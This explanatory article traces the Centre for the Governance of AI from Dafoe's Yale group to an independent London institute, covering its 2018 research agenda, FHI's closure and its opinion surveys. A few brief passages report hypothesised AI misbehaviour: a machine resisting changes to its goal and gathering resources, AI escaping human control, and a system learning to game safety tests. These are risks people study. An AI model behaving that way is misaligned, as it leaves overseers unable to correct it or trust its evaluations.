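# The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI): from Oxford research group to independent institute

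## What GovAI is and how it began at Yale and Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. Its staff study how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence, and they train people who want to work on this question. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started it as a research group at Yale University and then built it up at the University of Oxford. It left Oxford in 2021 and is now an independent non-profit led by Ben Garfinkel, one of its early researchers.

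GovAI says its purpose is to help decision-makers in government and industry through the transition to a world with advanced AI. It publishes research in reports and journals, and its staff also write analysis for particular government bodies and companies. The subjects range from how AI might help hackers or bioterrorists to its effects on jobs and the competition between the United States and China. Its training consists mainly of a three-month fellowship, which now takes more than a hundred people a year, and one-year visiting posts for researchers. At the end of 2025 the organisation had 40 full-time staff, including visitors, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most figures about GovAI, including these, come from GovAI itself. It has no official powers, so its effect depends on whether officials and companies use its work.

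### Some terms

GovAI's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), defines AI governance in its post *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* as the norms, laws, policies, politics and institutions, including those outside government, that shape how AI affects society. This would include a law requiring tests before a model's release and a company's internal rule about who may approve the release.

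In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) distinguished AI governance from the related technical field of AI safety. Safety researchers ask how to build a system that behaves as intended, while governance researchers study the people and institutions around the system, including their goals, incentives and resources. For example, once safety researchers have the problem of getting a model to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon, there is also the governance problem of deciding who checks that it refuses and what happens if it does not.

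Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier developers are the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a hundred days, would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

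### From Yale to Oxford

Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. According to *Allan Dafoe*, a staff profile from the Oxford Martin School, his research at Yale dealt with peace between great powers, the causes of peace among liberal states, and reputation and honour as motives for fighting. His early work on AI shared these concerns. According to *Governing the AI Revolution*, the notice for a talk he gave at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), he asked how rival actors could avoid an international arms race. At the time, he was both an assistant professor at Yale and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

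The Yale group was small. In July 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project gave Yale $299,320 for research on the global politics of advanced AI, according to its partner foundation, Good Ventures. The money was for two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and Dafoe's salary and relocation, since he was to do part of the work at FHI over the following year. Open Philanthropy then recommended a gift of £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford for the same research, and Oxford received the money.

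FHI, which closed in April 2024, was unusual for a university body in that its staff applied philosophy, mathematics and social science to very large questions about the future of humanity. James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, funded its start in 2005, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists three initial streams of work: human enhancement (using technology to improve human capacities), global catastrophic risks, and methods for thinking about such big questions. Enhancement received much of the attention in the early years, but from about 2011 the focus shifted to risks that could end or permanently cripple civilisation, above all advanced AI.

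Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was the main product of that shift. Two ideas from it and related work explain why AI looked so dangerous to people at FHI. The first is that a highly intelligent machine can have any goal, good or bad. The second is that almost any goal gives the machine a reason to gather resources and to prevent others from changing the goal, because both help it succeed. If that is right, people may be unable to correct a system much more capable than themselves once it is running, and a developer in a hurry may not discover the fault in time. Dafoe's training in political science was useful because why developers would hurry is more a question for that field than for computer science.

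In 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) set up a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, for which Bostrom received $1.5 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI safety. The Governance of AI Program followed in late 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors, and FHI was soon advertising an internship in AI policy and governance. The Future of Life Institute also awarded $276,000 for Dafoe's plans for the programme. Its web page *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), published long after the award, lists the four topics he meant to cover: Chinese AI research and policy thinking, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify agreements about AI, and the properties of AI systems that might guide how states approach them.

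In 2018 the programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe's research agenda from that August has the new name on its title page but still uses "Governance of AI Program" in the acknowledgements in its first footnote. The Centre remained part of FHI. By the end of 2019, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2019*, it had seven core researchers and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators, and its first fellowship had taken five people from more than 250 applicants.

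GovAI has given two dates for its founding. An earlier account used 2018, when the Centre was established at Oxford as a named academic body. Its website and the advertisement for its *Head of US Policy* now use 2016, when Dafoe's research group started at Yale, before the Centre or the Oxford programme existed. The Oxford Martin School says GovAI began at Oxford. Both dates are defensible because the director and the research carried over from Yale to Oxford. The 2016 date slightly better supports GovAI's description of itself as one of the first groups to study the policy implications of AI progress.

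### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe drafted the agenda in July 2017, while he was at Yale, and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. It runs to just over fifty pages and consists largely of questions. To show why they were urgent, he described a scenario in which, a year later, a leading lab concludes that a big push would give it, within 6 to 24 months, superhuman abilities in fields such as cyber operations, persuasion or AI research itself. He asked what advice anyone could give to the lab or to governments, and what international arrangements would need to be in place.

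He compared the field to planning a new city. Planners need to know the price and strength of steel, understand where developers, residents and businesses will clash, and have a master plan good enough for people to agree on. In AI governance, these needs correspond to the *technical landscape*, *AI politics* and *AI ideal governance*.

The technical landscape covers what AI could do, what goes into it and how fast it may advance. One of the questions here is how far performance improves with more training time, data and compute. Dafoe used a small formula to show how progress could come as a surprise. Let progress depend on three inputs and go only as far as the scarcest one allows:

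progress = min(X, Y, Z)

If Y and Z are at 1 and X is at 0, there is no progress. When X rises to 1, the whole effect arrives at once. An example would be a large stock of chips that can't be put to full use until there is a better algorithm. Anyone who tracked only the performance of finished systems would have little warning.

The technical landscape also includes the cost of safety. Dafoe thought the governance problem would probably be manageable without radical new institutions if developers could prevent catastrophe by spending an extra 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of a system. If safety costs more than development, and a small lead in performance is worth a great deal, developers have strong reasons to skimp on safety and governance becomes far harder.

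AI politics is about the interests of firms, governments, publics and researchers, and what happens when these conflict. A typical question is whether a technology race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. The reasoning is that a developer far ahead has time to stop and test, while one with a rival close behind would lose its place by doing so. Dafoe called this proposition plausible and asked whether it was robust. If it is true, leading developers have a reason to keep their methods from spreading, contrary to the custom of open publication in AI research. He also listed conditions that would make international cooperation easier, such as a shared sense of danger, mutual trust, and rules whose violation others could detect quickly. He thought violations would be harder to detect in AI than in other technologies, though technical inventions might help.

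Ideal governance is the study of what the main powers should build if they could cooperate. One question was which arrangements for preventing catastrophe would intrude least on people's freedom. Dafoe acknowledged that safety might require central control over AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. Institutions with such powers could become tyrannical, so he wanted researchers to study elections, courts, federalism and other checks. He admitted that this part of the agenda was the least developed. In a set of slides, Dafoe (2019) added another heading, *policy*, for turning long-term goals into concrete near-term action.

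### What the agenda took for granted

The agenda rests on the expectation that AI will probably become superhuman at most important tasks this century. For nearer dates, Dafoe relied on a survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI would outperform all humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25 per cent within two. He warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable because the respondents were not forecasting experts. He took no firm position on whether the change would be gradual or sudden.

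He also chose to concentrate on extreme risks: totalitarian rule aided by AI surveillance, war between great powers, AI systems that escape human control, and a slow loss of human values under competitive pressure. He wrote that this focus need not imply that these risks were probable. He was writing for people who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. The document contains little that would persuade readers who doubted that priority.

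He also had strong confidence in institutions. With the right ones, he wrote, the risks could be "radically reduced and plausibly eliminated", and without them it might take a technical miracle to come through safely. He asserted this more than he argued for it. He saw the relationship between China and the West, which was fairly good compared with that between parties to other arms races, as a point in favour of cooperation. That was reasonable in early 2018, but it has held up worse than anything else in the agenda.

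### What grew out of it

Several questions led to papers within about a year. Dafoe had asked whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. He and Garfinkel then modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks. According to GovAI's summary, they found that extra investment on both sides tends to help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. Dafoe had also suggested that people might agree to share future wealth while nobody yet knows who will hold it. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at GovAI developed this into the "windfall clause", under which AI developers would promise to give away a substantial part of their profits if they ever captured an extremely large share of the world economy.

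The agenda also covers larger subjects of later work. It has a section on public opinion, with the American reaction to the Sputnik satellite as its main example, and another on lost jobs and inequality. It singles out China as a poorly understood actor that needed study. It treats compute as an input to measure, and in one place as an asset that a state might close off. It sketches international bodies of increasing strength, from an agency that only sets safety standards to one that would control the dangerous technology itself.

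Most of the detailed work on frontier developers is missing. Dafoe did not propose licences for them, legal duties that begin at a certain amount of training compute, or routine testing of each new model for dangerous capabilities before release. He did observe that tests might fail because a capable system could learn to game them. He mentioned self-regulation by AI companies only in a footnote. These gaps are easy to understand, because there was no general-purpose product in wide use for a regulator to inspect. In GovAI's report for 2025, Garfinkel recalled that the most impressive systems at the time of the founding were "more or less toys", such as programs that played Go and Atari games.

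One offshoot became a separate organisation, the Cooperative AI Foundation. Dafoe had asked in the agenda whether AI could help people cooperate, for instance by mediating disputes, finding bargains between strangers, or holding parties to commitments they would otherwise be tempted to break. He pursued the idea with computer scientists under the name cooperative AI, and a commentary in *Nature* announced the new charity in May 2021. It began with a commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, to support research on AI systems that are better at cooperating. Its prospective trustees included Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The foundation has since moved towards the risks that arise when many AI agents, built by different companies, deal with one another. Researchers could apply for up to $1 million each to study these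 risks under its *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*.

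## The steps from Oxford centre to independent institute

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 but did not have its own legal entity until 2024. In between, it was a project inside charities run by others. Its researchers did much the same work throughout, but the changes affected who could hire staff, hold money and sign contracts, and who had final authority if something went wrong.

### The departure in 2021

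At Oxford, GovAI was part of FHI, a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy. Grants for its work went to the university, and appointments had to go through the university's procedures. GovAI's leaders could choose their research topics, but they needed the faculty's help to hire anyone to work on them.

This arrangement ended because DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. GovAI explained in a forum post announcing the change that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on Dafoe holding a dual appointment, which Oxford would not allow. The team decided to set up a non-profit instead.

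They had considered this before. A non-profit would have much lower administrative overhead and more freedom to take on new activities. Most of GovAI's members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so there was less reason to be part of one university. The post described the people GovAI wanted to support as the "longtermist" AI governance community, meaning those who give high priority to protecting the long-run future.

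Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI for most of its existence, was blunter. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), he wrote that GovAI left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty, and he did not mention the DeepMind offer. The two accounts are compatible, since the bureaucracy explains why GovAI's leaders were willing to leave and the offer explains why they did so in 2021. Each account also has an obvious bias. GovAI had reason to be polite, because several of its people still needed the university's approval to join the new organisation when it gave its account. Sandberg was writing after Oxford had closed his institute, and he warned readers that his history would not be unbiased.

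When GovAI announced the move, the new institute had little more than a placeholder website and a mailing list, and it was still forming a board and raising money.

### The relaunch under a sponsor

GovAI relaunched with Garfinkel as Acting Director. Under the original plan, Dafoe would have stayed on as co-leader. A reader of the first post objected to a DeepMind employee helping to lead a group that studies the regulation of AI companies. Whether or not the objection had any influence, Dafoe returned as President instead, advising the organisation and working on some research projects.

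GovAI kept close ties to Oxford after leaving the university. In its relaunch post, GovAI gave its address as the building that also housed FHI, the Global Priorities Institute (another Oxford research centre) and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the effective altruism movement. Garfinkel, the new organisation's director, was still a research fellow at FHI and the head of its AI governance team.

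GovAI also had no legal entity of its own. The Centre for Effective Altruism acted as its temporary fiscal sponsor, lending it legal status and administration. A fiscal sponsor usually receives the donations, employs the staff and signs the contracts, and its trustees are legally responsible for the project. This lets a new group start work without first registering a charity, opening bank accounts and setting up a payroll. The drawback is that the group's leaders run it day to day under the sponsor's authority.

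GovAI's own board at this stage was advisory, so it could recommend a course of action but had no legal power to impose one. Its five members were Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner.

In practice, though, GovAI was now much freer, because it could seek money and staff without going through the philosophy faculty. It immediately advertised for a chief of staff and research fellows. It kept its research, seminars and fellowships, planned a conference and student prizes, and considered making grants. The leaders expected to experiment for about two years and drop whatever did not seem to have enough impact.

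Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for effective altruism projects, sponsored GovAI until GovAI separated from it. GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, of which $1.1 million, more than a quarter, went on overheads, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). GovAI did not break down the overheads, so it is unclear how much was the cost of having a sponsor and how much was rent and other expenses that any organisation would have.

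### What happened to FHI

FHI stayed at Oxford and shrank. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, with desks in every available space. Open Philanthropy had granted it £13.3 million in 2018, and Sandberg wrote that the donation was the largest in the faculty's history at the time. He added that much of the money was never spent because the faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped hiring.

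According to a closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The journalist Tom Ough interviewed many of the people involved for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), and every former staff member he spoke to believed that the faculty had meant to throttle FHI's work. The university occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but by June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level. Staff had a joke unit of bureaucracy, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The university's procedures had a more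 serious effect on a COVID-19 forecasting project. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, was offered philanthropic money to extend it to the whole world, but the extension never happened because the procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because he wanted to pay outside software engineers.

When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with a short statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. The university praised the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. The statement did not address the freeze. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI.

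There is good evidence that FHI was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty complained of small things, such as staff who used Gmail instead of the university's email system or travelled without a risk assessment. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter that criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg conceded in his final report that FHI had not invested enough in university politics.

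In January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views, and it later told him that the affair had played no part in FHI's closure. The suspension still harmed FHI, because Bostrom could not contact his colleagues and the university would not discuss FHI's future with anyone but him, as its director.

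FHI's senior staff had talked about leaving the university too. They also considered joining one of the colleges or moving to the physics department. But they valued the Oxford name, and nothing came of these plans. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### Whether GovAI would have closed as well

If GovAI had remained inside FHI, it would probably have closed when FHI did. Sandberg said it had become FHI's largest team, so a hiring freeze would have hurt it badly, and the decision not to renew contracts applied to everyone who was left. He also recalled that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to a different faculty. GovAI wanted political scientists, lawyers and economists, so being in a philosophy faculty would have made hiring harder even without a freeze.

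It is less clear how GovAI would have fared if it had moved to another part of Oxford. GovAI was not responsible for Bostrom's management or FHI's bad relations with the faculty, and a different department might have welcomed it. The Global Priorities Institute was in the same faculty as FHI and was still operating when Ough wrote in November 2024. He thought its work was more recognisable to ordinary academics, which suggests that the faculty could tolerate an unusual institute if it behaved like a university department.

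Research on AI governance continued at Oxford after both GovAI and FHI had gone, so the university was not hostile to the subject. By 2024 the Oxford Martin School, which had funded FHI's first years, had an AI Governance Initiative, and Ord went to work there as a senior researcher.

To stay at Oxford, GovAI would have needed a new director acceptable to the university and a department willing to take it in, since its official status depended on Dafoe. Even with both, it would have had to follow the university's rules on hiring and salaries. It might well have survived as a small academic centre, but it probably could not have doubled its staff in two years, as it did after 2023. GovAI's leaders could not have known in 2021 that FHI would close. Dafoe's job offer forced them to make a decision that FHI's leaders could put off.

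### A legal body of its own

GovAI separated from Effective Ventures in 2024. It hoped the move would make it easier to build an international presence and work closely with partners. The separation also required a good deal of administrative work. GovAI more than doubled its operations team that year, partly to take over functions that Effective Ventures had managed, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

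GovAI began at Oxford and has its main office in England, but it is now legally an American charity with a British subsidiary, GovAI UK. Under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the American parent is exempt from federal income tax, and American donors can generally deduct their gifts. GovAI UK is a company limited by guarantee, which means that it has no shareholders and its members promise to pay a fixed sum, usually very small, if it fails. Each organisation has its own staff, activities and board, but the parent wholly controls GovAI UK.

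This gave GovAI direct control of its money and contracts for the first time, along with full responsibility for them. In 2025 it completed its first audit, covering the 2024 accounts, and it has since hired a general counsel.

The advisory board became a formal board of directors, with legal duties and final authority over the organisation, including over its chief executive. Dafoe and Cotra left at this point, while McCauley, Ord and Toner stayed. After vetting dozens of candidates, the board invited Jeffrey Ding and Ó hÉigeartaigh to join. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, had been a GovAI affiliate at the time of the relaunch. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then at Cambridge, was the former FHI administrator who had criticised its dealings with Oxford.

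The British board was smaller. Its three members were Ord, Anderljung and Paul Harding, GovAI's operations manager. Anderljung and Harding were employees, so outside oversight of the British company rested mainly with Ord and the American parent.

### Growth and the move to London

GovAI has grown quickly since the separation, by its own figures.

| Year | Full-time staff at the end of the year | Spending during the year |
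|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 20 | $3.9 million |
| 2024 | 30 | $6.07 million |
| 2025 | 40 | $11.9 million |

In 2025 spending almost doubled while the number of staff rose by a third. This was partly because GovAI counts payments to its three-month fellows as staff costs, and it took on many more fellows that year. Staff costs were about 60 per cent of spending in both years. Spending on facilities and equipment also rose sharply, from about $0.6 million (10 per cent of the budget) in 2024 to about $2.4 million (roughly 20 per cent) in 2025, which included the one-off cost of fitting out a new office.

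GovAI moved from Oxford to a new office in King's Cross, central London, in April 2025, a little ahead of schedule. It had been outgrowing its old premises and wanted to be closer to policymakers, other civil society groups and a larger pool of possible recruits. It expected its enlarged operations team to let it add up to 30 staff over the following years and run the office as a meeting place for the field. In 2026, it began setting up a second office in Washington.

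In 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates and directors. They included more than a dozen research scholars on one-year visiting posts. The page does not separate full-time from part-time staff, so the total is not directly comparable with the numbers in the table.

Garfinkel still leads GovAI, now as Executive Director. Georg Arndt is Chief of Staff, Valerie Belu is Director of Talent and Katherine Gilmore is Head of Operations. John Halstead is Director of Research. He joined GovAI as a research scholar, became a research fellow in 2025, and then took over the team that studies how people could use AI to cause serious harm. Markus Anderljung, who had led research and policy work for several years, is now Principal Researcher.

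The American board's four directors are Ding, McCauley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toner. Ord, who was the last of FHI's senior researchers on the board, is no longer a member. Dafoe has not been on the board since 2024. He is one of more than twenty affiliates and works at Google DeepMind as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance.

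## Surveys of the public, researchers and officials

In June 2018, before Dafoe released his research agenda, he and Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, surveyed the opinions of 2,000 American adults. GovAI's researchers have since helped to survey machine learning researchers and government officials. They have also polled experts on AI developers' safety practices and on setting risk thresholds.

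### American opinion in 2018

The polling firm YouGov ran the first survey online between 6 and 14 June 2018. It interviewed 2,387 people, kept 2,000 who matched the adult population by gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers, partly by how people had voted in 2016. YouGov recruits from people who have already signed up to take surveys, so there is no response rate in the usual sense. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) explain in *Artificial Intelligence* that they registered their analysis in advance, which keeps researchers from searching the data for a striking result and presenting it as the one they were looking for.

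Respondents read a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, and then said how much they supported developing it. Forty-one per cent supported it, 22 per cent opposed it, 28 per cent took neither side and 10 per cent did not know. Support was 57 per cent among college graduates and 29 per cent among people with no more than a high school education. It was also higher among men than women (47 against 35 per cent) and rose with income. Zhang and Dafoe suggest this may be because the less enthusiastic groups hold jobs that are easier to automate.

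Another question in the American survey came from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey. It asked whether robots and AI are "technologies that require careful management". In the American survey 82 per cent agreed and 6 per cent disagreed, compared with 88 and 7 per cent in the EU. The statement specifies no rule, cost or regulator, so someone could agree with it and still oppose almost any particular law.

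Half the respondents had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, and 49 per cent had as much in the US military. Forty-one per cent had that much confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public interest, but only 26 per cent did in the federal government. Facebook did worst, with more than four in ten having no confidence in it. Respondents had less confidence in every large company named than in "tech companies" as a group.

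Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each of 13 problems carefully. Each respondent rated five problems from 0 to 3, and all 13 averaged above 2. Surveillance, fake and harmful online content, cyberattacks and data privacy ranked highest when they combined importance with perceived likelihood. All four were prominent in the news at the time.

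Respondents gave lower ratings to the extreme risks at the centre of Dafoe's agenda. One of the 13 problems was an accident with AI in a military or critical system that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Respondents rated it less important than AI systems that act against their users' values, for example by injuring someone. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that people rate a disaster as less important if they consider it improbable. In a separate task, respondents judged 15 global risks, and harm from AI ranked near the bottom of GovAI's tables for both likelihood and severity.

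### The views of AI researchers

In September and October 2019, a larger team emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team offered a one-in-ten chance of a $250 gift card, and 524 people (17 per cent) answered at least some of the questions. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) compared the answers with those of the public in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

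For the question on trust, researchers had to imagine that an organisation could strongly influence advanced AI and say how much they trusted it to do so "in the best interests of the public".

| Average score, from 0 to 3 | Researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the US military | 0.73 (those working in the US) | 1.56 |
| Trust in the United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Importance of managing US–China competition over AI | 1.77 | 2.52 |

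The comparison is rough because the public had answered slightly different questions about trust more than a year earlier, but the gaps are wide for such a short scale. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that researchers might have given competition with China a low score because they doubted that careful management by companies and governments would reduce the danger, even if they took it seriously.

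The researchers gave their highest scores, above 2, to scientific associations and to intergovernmental research organisations such as the physics laboratory CERN. The European Union followed at 1.98. These bodies had only a small role in developing or managing AI. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well, while Facebook and the Chinese firms scored badly.

Respondents' views on military work depended heavily on its use. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics. If their own employer took up autonomous weapons work, 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. There was a recent precedent in 2018, when some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven,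 a computer vision project for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In the survey, 59 per cent supported that decision and 9 per cent opposed it. Threatening to resign in a questionnaire carries no risk, though, so the 31 per cent is best read as a measure of feeling. The Minerva Research Initiative, a social science programme of the US Defense Department, partly funded the survey.

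Researchers in the survey also seemed willing to accept some limits on open publication. While 84 per cent thought authors must always share a general description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. Fifty-nine per cent also agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it.

### Forecasts of machine intelligence

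Both surveys included forecasts. The public's forecasts were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today better than the median human". Zhang and Dafoe reported that the median respondent gave this a 54 per cent chance by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068. Thirty-four per cent expected the result to be bad for humanity, including 12 per cent who thought it could be extremely bad, possibly causing human extinction, while 26 per cent expected it to be good. But slightly more people supported developing it than opposed it, by 31 to 27 per cent.

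The median of 54 per cent is probably an artefact of how the survey handled "don't know" answers. Likelihoods were coded as the midpoints of ranges, such as 30, 50 and 70 per cent, and 54 is not one of them. But 54 was the average answer, and Zhang and Dafoe generally replaced each "don't know" with the average. The median respondent therefore probably made no forecast. Without the replacements, the median would most likely have been 50 or 70 per cent.

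Zhang and Dafoe also combined the individual forecasts into a single curve, using the same method as an earlier survey of AI experts. The public's curve reached a 50% chance in 2026, while that of the experts, who were surveyed in 2016 with a stricter definition, reached it in 2061. The difference in definition is unlikely to explain the 35-year gap, because a pilot survey that asked Americans about "human-level AI" had produced similarly early dates. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave forecasts close to those of the earlier experts, with a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, as the team reported in a companion paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

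By December 2026, the date the public predicted has arrived, but no AI system yet does almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person. The researchers' date is too far off to test, but it now looks too late. One example in the 2018 definition was asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent would ask, which chatbots now do routinely. GovAI's director observed at the start of 2026 that people with no technical training can have AI build complex software for them. Experts have already underestimated the pace of progress on at least one narrower subject. A GovAI study of biological risks found that language models had passed levels of ability that experts had not expected until after 2030.

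### How wording changes the result

In the earlier survey, in 2016, 47 per cent of researchers thought AI safety deserved more priority than it had. In 2019 the figure was 68 per cent, but the definition of safety research had changed, so it is hard to tell how much opinion had shifted. In 2016 it meant work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than at improving what AI can do, and the examples included long-term existential risk. In 2019 it meant "making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what their operators intend.

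A researcher who wanted reliable software but considered talk of extinction silly could have answered no in 2016 and yes in 2019 without a change of mind. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the definitions might explain the rise. Testing this would have required giving each definition to a random half of the sample. Zhang and Dafoe had run a similar test on the "careful management" question, where some people read about AI, some about robots and some about both. The wording made no detectable difference, so a change of words does not always matter.

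The choice of answers can matter as much as the question. In the 2018 survey 38 per cent of respondents either took neither side on developing AI or did not know. If a pollster dropped them and reported only those with a view, support would rise from 41 per cent to 65 per cent:

41 ÷ (41 + 22) = 0.65

Zhang and Dafoe cited a Northeastern University and Gallup poll in which 77 per cent expected AI's effect on life and work to be positive and 23 per cent negative, with nobody in between. The question was different from GovAI's, but a reader who saw only that poll would think Americans much more positive about AI than one who saw only the GovAI survey. Sampling error is small compared with this difference. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults.

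Making people choose between racing and cooperating with China can also create a conflict that they do not feel. Zhang and Dafoe asked separately whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's answer to one question was almost no help in predicting their answer to the other.

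### Shallow opinions and missing researchers

Many respondents to the 2018 survey knew little about AI. They were asked which of ten technologies use it. All ten do, but only 36 per cent chose Google Search and 28 per cent chose recommendations for films or books. Some respondents were not paying attention. About a third of those who were asked about robotics instead, with the same list, did not select industrial robots.

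The numerical answers are even less reliable. Taken literally, the average probabilities for the 15 global risks imply that about eight of them would strike within ten years, each harming at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe warned against reading the numbers this way and suggested that respondents had tended to choose answers near the middle of the scale. Respondents also gave much the same answers about whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminates, regardless of whether the question mentioned 10, 20 or 50 years. When people have not thought about a subject, their survey answers are a poor guide to how they would react to an actual law or accident.

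The researchers knew the subject, but five in six did not reply. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents and saw no worrying bias, although respondents were more likely to be academics and had published less influential work by one common measure. The comparison could not detect differences in opinion, and people who care about the ethics of AI may be more willing to spend 17 minutes on a questionnaire about it.

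If 68 per cent of the 17 per cent who replied wanted more priority for safety, about 46 per cent of those who did not reply would have to agree for that to be the majority view among all 3,030 people. That seems likely under the broad definition used in 2019. The finding that 31 per cent might resign over autonomous weapons is less reliable, because researchers with strong objections to military work had more reason to reply.

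### Surveys of officials

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's release. The officials were variously worried, hopeful and unsure about AI, and they expected serious risks to society. The timing was fortunate because it let the team measure opinion before the surge in public attention. But the paper appeared in *PLOS ONE* in October 2025, more than two years after the second wave, and by then the officials had far more experience of AI.

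According to GovAI's summary of a 2026 survey of 185 officials, most use AI daily for routine tasks, but doubts about accuracy and security hold back wider use. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

Reported AI use varies widely across other surveys, depending on who takes part. Gallup found that 43 per cent of American public-sector employees used AI at all in late 2025 and 21 per cent used it frequently. In Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), six in ten American policymakers reported using it at least once a day, most often for background research and writing. According to ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries found that more than 70 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent thought their governments used it effectively. GovAI's result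 is close to the one for policymakers and well above Gallup's, so it is not a reliable estimate for government workers in general.

Enthusiasts may also be more willing to answer questions about AI. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that 75 per cent of users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40 per cent of non-users. If users are more likely to take part, a survey will overstate both use and optimism.

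### The AI SHARE database and later polls

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), by Noemi Dreksler of GovAI and five co-authors, synthesizes polls and academic studies, mainly from Britain and the United States. It draws on AI SHARE, a database that a laboratory at Purdue University built to follow trends in opinion. According to Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, the database holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. Its makers argued there that policymakers who neglect public opinion may be making a strategic mistake. Researchers can compare the questions to check whether an apparent trend comes from a change in wording. The studies date from 2014 to 2023, so they include only the first year or so of mass use of chatbots.

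Polls from 2025 suggest that Americans are still ambivalent about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits, much as in its 2022 survey, and that AI was not a polarised issue. In Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), more Americans expected AI to make things better than worse. People may welcome the AI they use and still fear a much more powerful kind, so this does not contradict the pessimism about high-level machine intelligence in 2018.

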